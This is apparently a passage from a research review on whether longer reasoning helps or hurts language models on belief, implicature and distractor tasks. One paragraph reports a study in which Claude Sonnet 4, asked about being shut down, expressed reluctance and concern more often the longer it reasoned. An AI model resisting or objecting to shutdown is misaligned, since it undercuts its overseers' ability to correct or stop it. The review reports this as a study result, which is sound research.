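The "shoes" opening did best every time, and the length of the reasoning doesn't explain why. For Llama 3 8B, the reasoning averaged 173 tokens with the "shoes" opening and 168 with the other on ToMATO, and 125 and 135 on ToMBench. This is fairly direct evidence that the form of the reasoning matters even when its length barely changes.

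On ToMATO's second-order questions, Llama 3 70B also improved on both true and false beliefs, from 74.9% to 79.3% when one character was right about the other's state of mind and from 62.7% to 67.0% when the character was wrong.

However, some of the effect may come from formatting. Replacing the name with "others" lowered Llama 3 8B's score on ToMATO to 29.4%, and a slight rewording lowered it to 16.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the sentence to the prompt instead of the response was also less effective, and lowered GPT-4o mini's ToMBench score from 60.2% to 56.3%.

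Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the method works because it makes the reasoning more faithful. They had GPT-4o mini judge pairs of correct responses from the same model. For Llama 3 8B on ToMATO, the judge preferred the "shoes" response in 18% of pairs and the "step-by-step" one in 14%, and called the rest ties. For Llama 3 70B on ToMBench, it preferred the "step-by-step" response slightly more often. They told the judge to consider truthfulness and to solve the question itself, so its preferences are weak evidence of whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

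One of their examples shows how hard it is to recognise an invented mental state on ToMATO. Liam asks Ethan whether everything is okay, and Ethan says that he has just been busy. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels. With the "shoes" opening, Llama 3 8B answered that Liam is concerned but perhaps worried about getting involved. Nothing in the conversation suggests this worry, and Liam goes on to press Ethan and offer to look through his finances. The answer still matches the key, which comes from what the role-playing model privately wrote. A method can therefore score better on this test by attributing a feeling for which the reader has no evidence.

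### What ties each mental state to the text

The "shoes" opening only names a character, so nothing in the method stops the model from inventing a feeling. SimToM is much stricter on ToMi, because the filtered story should contain only sentences from the original. A program could check that the model added nothing, but finding a wrongly deleted event would require a record of who perceived what. PICTURE makes such mistakes easier to see. A statement that Liam doesn't know Owen moved the radish refers to a particular event, so a reader can check where Liam was at the time.

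Thought-tracing links a character's belief both to what the character perceived and to what the character then did. When the question is where a character thinks a moved object is, perception is usually enough, since it determines what the character should believe. Perception doesn't determine motives or feelings in the same way, so most of the evidence for them has to come from the character's actions, and several motives can explain the same action.

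## Whether the problem is particular to beliefs about minds

Gong and colleagues attribute part of the damage from long reasoning to ambiguity, which they think leads the model to search in many directions and change answers that were already right. Researchers have found similar harm in counting, logic puzzles and the interpretation of ordinary words, sometimes with better control over how much the model reasons. These tasks involve nobody's beliefs, which suggests that the problem is not particular to reasoning about minds.

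### Irrelevant details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits they had if they had an apple and an orange. The correct answer was always 2. The researchers inserted up to five irrelevant probability statements or snippets of Python code between the description and the question.

They varied the length of reasoning by asking the model for a particular amount, and separately by letting it choose how much to reason, collecting five responses to each question and comparing the shorter with the longer. Comparing responses to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but a response could still be long because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

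When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell as that amount increased, from nearly 100% to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five probability statements, but only when the researchers did not set the length of its reasoning, so this is weaker evidence that length caused the errors. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the probability statements and improved with more reasoning on the code.

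In the traces, models often got distracted, considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material. They also tried to use everything in the prompt. A model that did this with a story about Sally might look for significance in a passing remark about her day.

Irrelevant details don't always have this effect. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high when models reasoned longer on GSM-IC, an existing set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added.

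A second task is closer to inventing a motive. Models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours correlated with the real grades at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study hours less and sleep and stress more. Those factors sound relevant, as distraction does to whether Sally noticed the marble moving. Giving the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected the problem. Qwen3-32B became more accurate with longer reasoning even without examples.

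Gema and colleagues also used 200 logic puzzles in which clues determine who has which property. When Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 chose how long to reason, their longer responses were less accurate. In the longest traces, the models tried one arrangement after another and questioned sound deductions. When the models were given set reasoning budgets, the results were mixed. A model can check each step in these puzzles against the clues, so steps that are hard to verify can't be the only reason long reasoning goes wrong.

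One of their tests did involve a mental state, though it was the model's own. When asked how it felt about being shut down, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed acceptance in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. The longer answers described reluctance and concern but often questioned whether these feelings were real. Acceptance rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and barely changed for R1.

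### Details that resemble the answer

A distractor lowers scores more when it resembles the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of material to questions from 11 data sets: random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading passages written for each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with misleading passages.

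Their largest reported fall, 80.6% for a small model distilled from R1, is based on a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. The model's score of 0.8% on one task therefore made the fall much larger. With an ordinary average, it would be about 45%.

As the added material became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning probably came from considering whether the material was relevant. Lee and colleagues describe this as accuracy falling with more computation, but the comparison varies the distractors and not the amount of reasoning, so confusing material could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors.

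When Qwen3-4B answered the fruit-counting kind of question wrongly, its attention to the irrelevant text was much higher than when it answered correctly. Attention here means how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. This is again a correlation, so it doesn't establish that drawing on the distractors caused the errors.

Belief stories contain many similar distractors. When a marble passes through several containers, each container is a plausible answer to some question about the story, and a model has to pick the one that matches the character and time in the question.

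Lee and colleagues had some success with training that rewards a model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information before it answers. With misleading passages, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded the use of the right information. They did not test this training on belief questions.

### A familiar puzzle with a different question

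Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes, and some of the errors they found came from models recognising the paradox. One question describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (the answer is 1).

Models often began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's mathematics. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse as they reasoned for longer. Irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy when added, most clearly for o3, presumably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

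Claude made a similar mistake when it called the story of Adu's flower "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer. But Claude also failed on the flower story with thinking off, whereas more reasoning made errors more common on the paradox questions.

### Simple questions that models already answer correctly

Evidence from ordinary simple questions is much more favourable to reasoning. For *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 1,327 easy general questions from 72 fields and 133 easy mathematics problems. One asks for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. They kept a general question only if Llama 4 Maverick, a model that doesn't reason at length, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts.

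This selection leaves little room for reasoning to help and plenty for it to harm. Accuracy rose anyway in models that can run with thinking off or on:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

Most of this overthinking was therefore wasteful but not harmful. But Aggarwal and colleagues also describe models that found the right answer, went on thinking, introduced conflicting information and ended up wrong. They found these cases by generating 128 responses per model and selecting examples in which the difference in performance was robust. Because they selected the examples, we can't use them to estimate how often models abandon a correct answer.

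The study also found that each irrelevant answer option added about 42 tokens of thinking. If that rate applied to HiToM, its 15 options would add about 460 more tokens than four options would. This makes it more plausible that removing the options helped R1 partly by shortening its reasoning, though the study used different questions and models.

### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, to predict where reasoning would hurt models' performance. They adapted six such tasks from psychology experiments and found that reasoning made models much worse on three.

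In the first, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and has to judge whether a new string follows them too. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview (57.7%) on a subset of 440 problems. These are different models, so the 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence about reasoning.

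The second task was to recognise a face among others that fit the same verbal description, and all six models tested did worse with a chain of thought. In the third, models learned a list of labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Reasoning made them take up to 331% more passes through the list to learn every label. Liu and colleagues attribute the same failure in humans to a bias towards general rules when people explain things in words.

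That bias could matter for true-belief questions. "Someone who left the room doesn't know about the move" is a good general rule, but it fails when a character leaves and later sees the object. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of the six tasks involves judging what somebody believes.

On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently hurt. It generally helped models spot logical contradictions and choose between apartments with hundreds of features, and it made little difference when they imagined tilting glasses of water. Liu and colleagues suggest that models know more formal logic than the people in the original experiment and can look back at every feature of an apartment. The tasks where deliberation hurts people are therefore only a rough guide to where reasoning hurts models, though a better one than chance. Reasoning hurt in a significantly larger share of the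 study's 50 comparisons than of 378 earlier comparisons of answers with and without a chain of thought.

### How "some" stops meaning "not all"

The experiment that controls reasoning most closely is about language. A listener who hears "Some boys play" normally concludes that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew that all of them played would have said so. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. The sentence is still literally true if all the boys play.

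In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues asked 40 open models and seven closed ones whether they would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". "Yes" reflects the ordinary reading and "no" the literal one. For models with a thinking switch, such as Qwen3, the researchers kept the weights fixed and changed only how much the model thought.

Psychology gives a reason to expect that more thinking would strengthen the ordinary reading. Adults take longer to reject "Some elephants are mammals" as a description than to accept it, and reject it less often under time pressure, although researchers dispute what this means. In most of the models, full-length thinking weakened the ordinary reading. The table shows the change in Qwen3-8B's share of ordinary readings, in percentage points, compared with thinking off. The second column is for "or", which usually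 implies "not both".

| Thinking allowed | "some" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A little thinking therefore made Qwen3-8B much more likely to read "some" as "not all", but a lot of thinking almost eliminated that reading. These figures come from only about 30 sentences per word. On a larger set of 300 per word, full thinking lowered both readings by 37.7 points. Raising GPT-5's effort setting from minimal to high also lowered them, by 20.6 points for "some" and 18.8 for "or".

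Full thinking helped Qwen3-8B with some kinds of unstated meaning. If somebody asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the listener has to infer from context that the answer is no. Full thinking raised the model's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of such indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. Its 6.5-point gain on another set of indirect answers could be due to chance. *BrainBench* (2026) similarly found that, on common-sense questions, extended thinking helped with social intent but hurt performance on some trick questions about the scope of words and about everyday physics.

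### Forcing an answer along the trace

Kou and colleagues forced answers partway through the trace to find out when the reading changes, as Caldarella and colleagues did with questions about images. Kou's group cut each trace after set numbers of tokens, from 0 to 2,048, instead of at line breaks.

They also calculated a score that doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to give:

L = log [p(ordinary reading) / p(literal reading)]

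Here p is the probability the model assigns to each answer after the shortened trace. L is positive if the model favours the ordinary reading and negative if it favours the literal one.

With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In 67.4% of its traces, an early forced answer was "not all" and the final answer was literal. This is a lenient count, because a single "not all" at any of up to eight points was enough.

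The early rise didn't occur in Qwen3-32B, where the ordinary reading only declined, mostly after the first 128 tokens. Forced answers can also mislead, because interrupting the model may produce an answer that doesn't match any conclusion it had reached. On words such as "good", which often implies "not excellent", two Qwen3.5 models' forced answers jumped towards the ordinary reading early in the trace, while L continued to favour the literal one.

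Still, the method provides evidence that a researcher can't get from reading a trace. Kou and colleagues predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the change. These words came just before it in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed, and they appeared in 39.1% of those that didn't. A researcher who read the traces and blamed the word "technically" would probably have been wrong, and could make the same mistake by blaming a sentence about Sally being distracted.

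If the early answer is better, the model could use it. Kou and colleagues took the answer after 128 tokens for questions about what someone who says a sentence with "some" or "or" believes. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the relevant test questions rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, which is still very low.

As with the "shoes" opening, what the model was reasoning about also made a large difference here. Starting the trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of "not all" readings from 1.3% to 44.9%, while a neutral sentence of the same length raised it only to 11.5%.

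### Models that differ and the wording of the question

Of the 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four moved the other way, one became more literal only when the options were "yes" and "no", and five showed no significant change. Some of Kou and colleagues' preregistered predictions also failed. For example, Qwen3-14B's average over all the logical words they tested did not fall.

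DeepSeek-V4 is one of the exceptions. Thinking made the ordinary reading of "some" more common, by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the Flash version. The researchers tested both versions only with yes-or-no questions, so thinking might just have made them more likely to say "yes".

A greater tendency to say "yes" after thinking seems to explain much of the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With yes-or-no questions, thinking raised its rate of ordinary readings of "some" by 21.2 points. But thinking also made it say "yes" more often when the speaker's sentence was removed, and give the ordinary reading less often when the question was reworded so that "no" was the ordinary answer. With three options, thinking lowered the rate of ordinary readings by 5.1 points for "some" and 15.6 for "or". Claude Opus 4.8 shifted slightly towards the ordinary reading with both wordings of the yes-or-no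 question, and barely changed with three options.

Wording affected Qwen3-8B as well. When "no" was the ordinary answer, thinking raised its ordinary readings by 22.7 points from almost zero. The three-option version avoids this problem, and there thinking lowered ordinary readings of "some" by 34.0 points. But that version asks whether the second sentence follows from the first, which sounds like a logic exercise, where the literal answer is correct. The shift away from ordinary readings appears in 21 of the 24 models tested with this version, so it is probably real, but its size depends on how the question is worded.

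Training can also change how a model interprets words even when it doesn't think before answering. When OLMo 3 answered immediately, its rate of ordinary readings of "some" fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of thinking. Separately trained models such as R1 and V3 could also differ in this way.

### Taking an inference away and adding one

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that long reasoning makes models invent mental states. The yes-or-no version asks what the speaker believes, so it is also a belief question. The belief that not all the boys play is unstated but well supported, yet thinking for longer makes most of the models decline to attribute it to the speaker. On true-belief questions, long reasoning is supposed to have the opposite effect, making a model attribute a false belief that the story doesn't support.

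Both errors may start in the same way, with the model setting aside an ordinary assumption because the text doesn't strictly guarantee it. A model thinking about "some" considers that perhaps all the boys play, a possibility a listener would normally dismiss. A model thinking about Sally likewise considers that she perhaps missed the move.

After that, the two cases differ. With "some", the open possibility is enough for the literal answer. With Sally, the model has to go from "she may have missed it" to "she missed it", which doesn't follow logically. Something else, such as the familiar story or the word "thinks", must lead it to attribute a false belief. If "thinks" weakly implies that a belief is false, as Trott and colleagues suggest, then reading the word more literally should *reduce* false-belief over-attribution.

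ImplicatureX tests whether models recognise an implicature in some items and notice in others that the context cancels it. When Kou and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B, thinking lowered recognition of implicatures carried by words such as "some" from 100% to 65.2%, but raised detection of cancellations from 46.4% to 94.2%. This resembles o3-mini's trade-off between true and false beliefs.

More reasoning also made one model less sensitive to what a speaker knows. "Some of the boxes are empty" implies "not all" if the speaker has looked in every box, but not if there are boxes left to check. At low effort, the open model gpt-oss-120b drew this inference 84.0 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge. At high effort, the gap was 62.5 points. The evidence is thin because this was the only model that made much use of the speaker's knowledge without much thinking.

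### What each explanation predicts

The studies suggest four explanations for the harm, and each predicts a different pattern on belief questions as reasoning gets longer.

| Explanation | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Reality questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details distract the model | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Small errors accumulate over many steps | Worse in long stories | Worse in long stories | Worse in long stories, but probably less so |
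| The model shifts towards strict logic | More doubt about what the character noticed | More doubt about whether the character remains unaware | Little change |
| The model applies a familiar template | Worse | Better | Little change |

Accumulating errors are the easiest to put into numbers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which one mistake spoils the result, such as rearranging a list move by move. They assume that the chance of an error at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is the initial error rate and γ/L is the amount by which it grows with each step. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most:

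exp[−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)]

With ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/L at 0.001, the formula gives about 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, close to GPT-4o's actual scores of 78% and 34%. For a Sally-Anne story with three events, it gives 94%. Accumulated errors should therefore affect few answers about short stories, unless the model goes over the events many times and makes new mistakes. Going over them again can also correct mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

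This explanation fits HiToM better than it fits ToMi. On HiToM, three of the reasoning models fell behind only on second-order and higher questions, though the output limit could have caused the same pattern.

The changes in o3-mini's answers on the reworded ToMi stories look more like the use of a false-belief template than general distraction. With more effort, it got more false-belief questions right and more true-belief questions wrong, whereas general distraction should have lowered both scores. The reasoning models Kim and colleagues tested also remained nearly perfect on questions about facts. But o1 became less biased towards false beliefs with more effort, so thinking for longer doesn't always lead a model to apply the template.

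A shift towards strict logic has the least support as an explanation for belief questions. Thinking made Qwen3-8B interpret a few logical words more literally, but it also improved the model's understanding of indirect answers. Working out what Sally knows seems more like understanding an indirect answer. A strict reader might also answer that her belief isn't stated in the story, but most belief tests don't offer that option.

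The distraction and template explanations predict opposite effects from adding irrelevant details to a true-belief story. If such details distract the model, more of them should produce more errors. If the story's resemblance to Sally-Anne misleads the model, extra details could produce fewer errors, as they did when o3 no longer recognised the birthday paradox.

Long reasoning also hurts models' performance when they count fruit or classify strings of letters, so the harm is not particular to questions about minds. The kind of wrong answer may be particular to belief questions, however. A distracted model could choose any container in the story, but with more reasoning effort o3-mini seems to have increasingly favoured the answer that makes the character mistaken.
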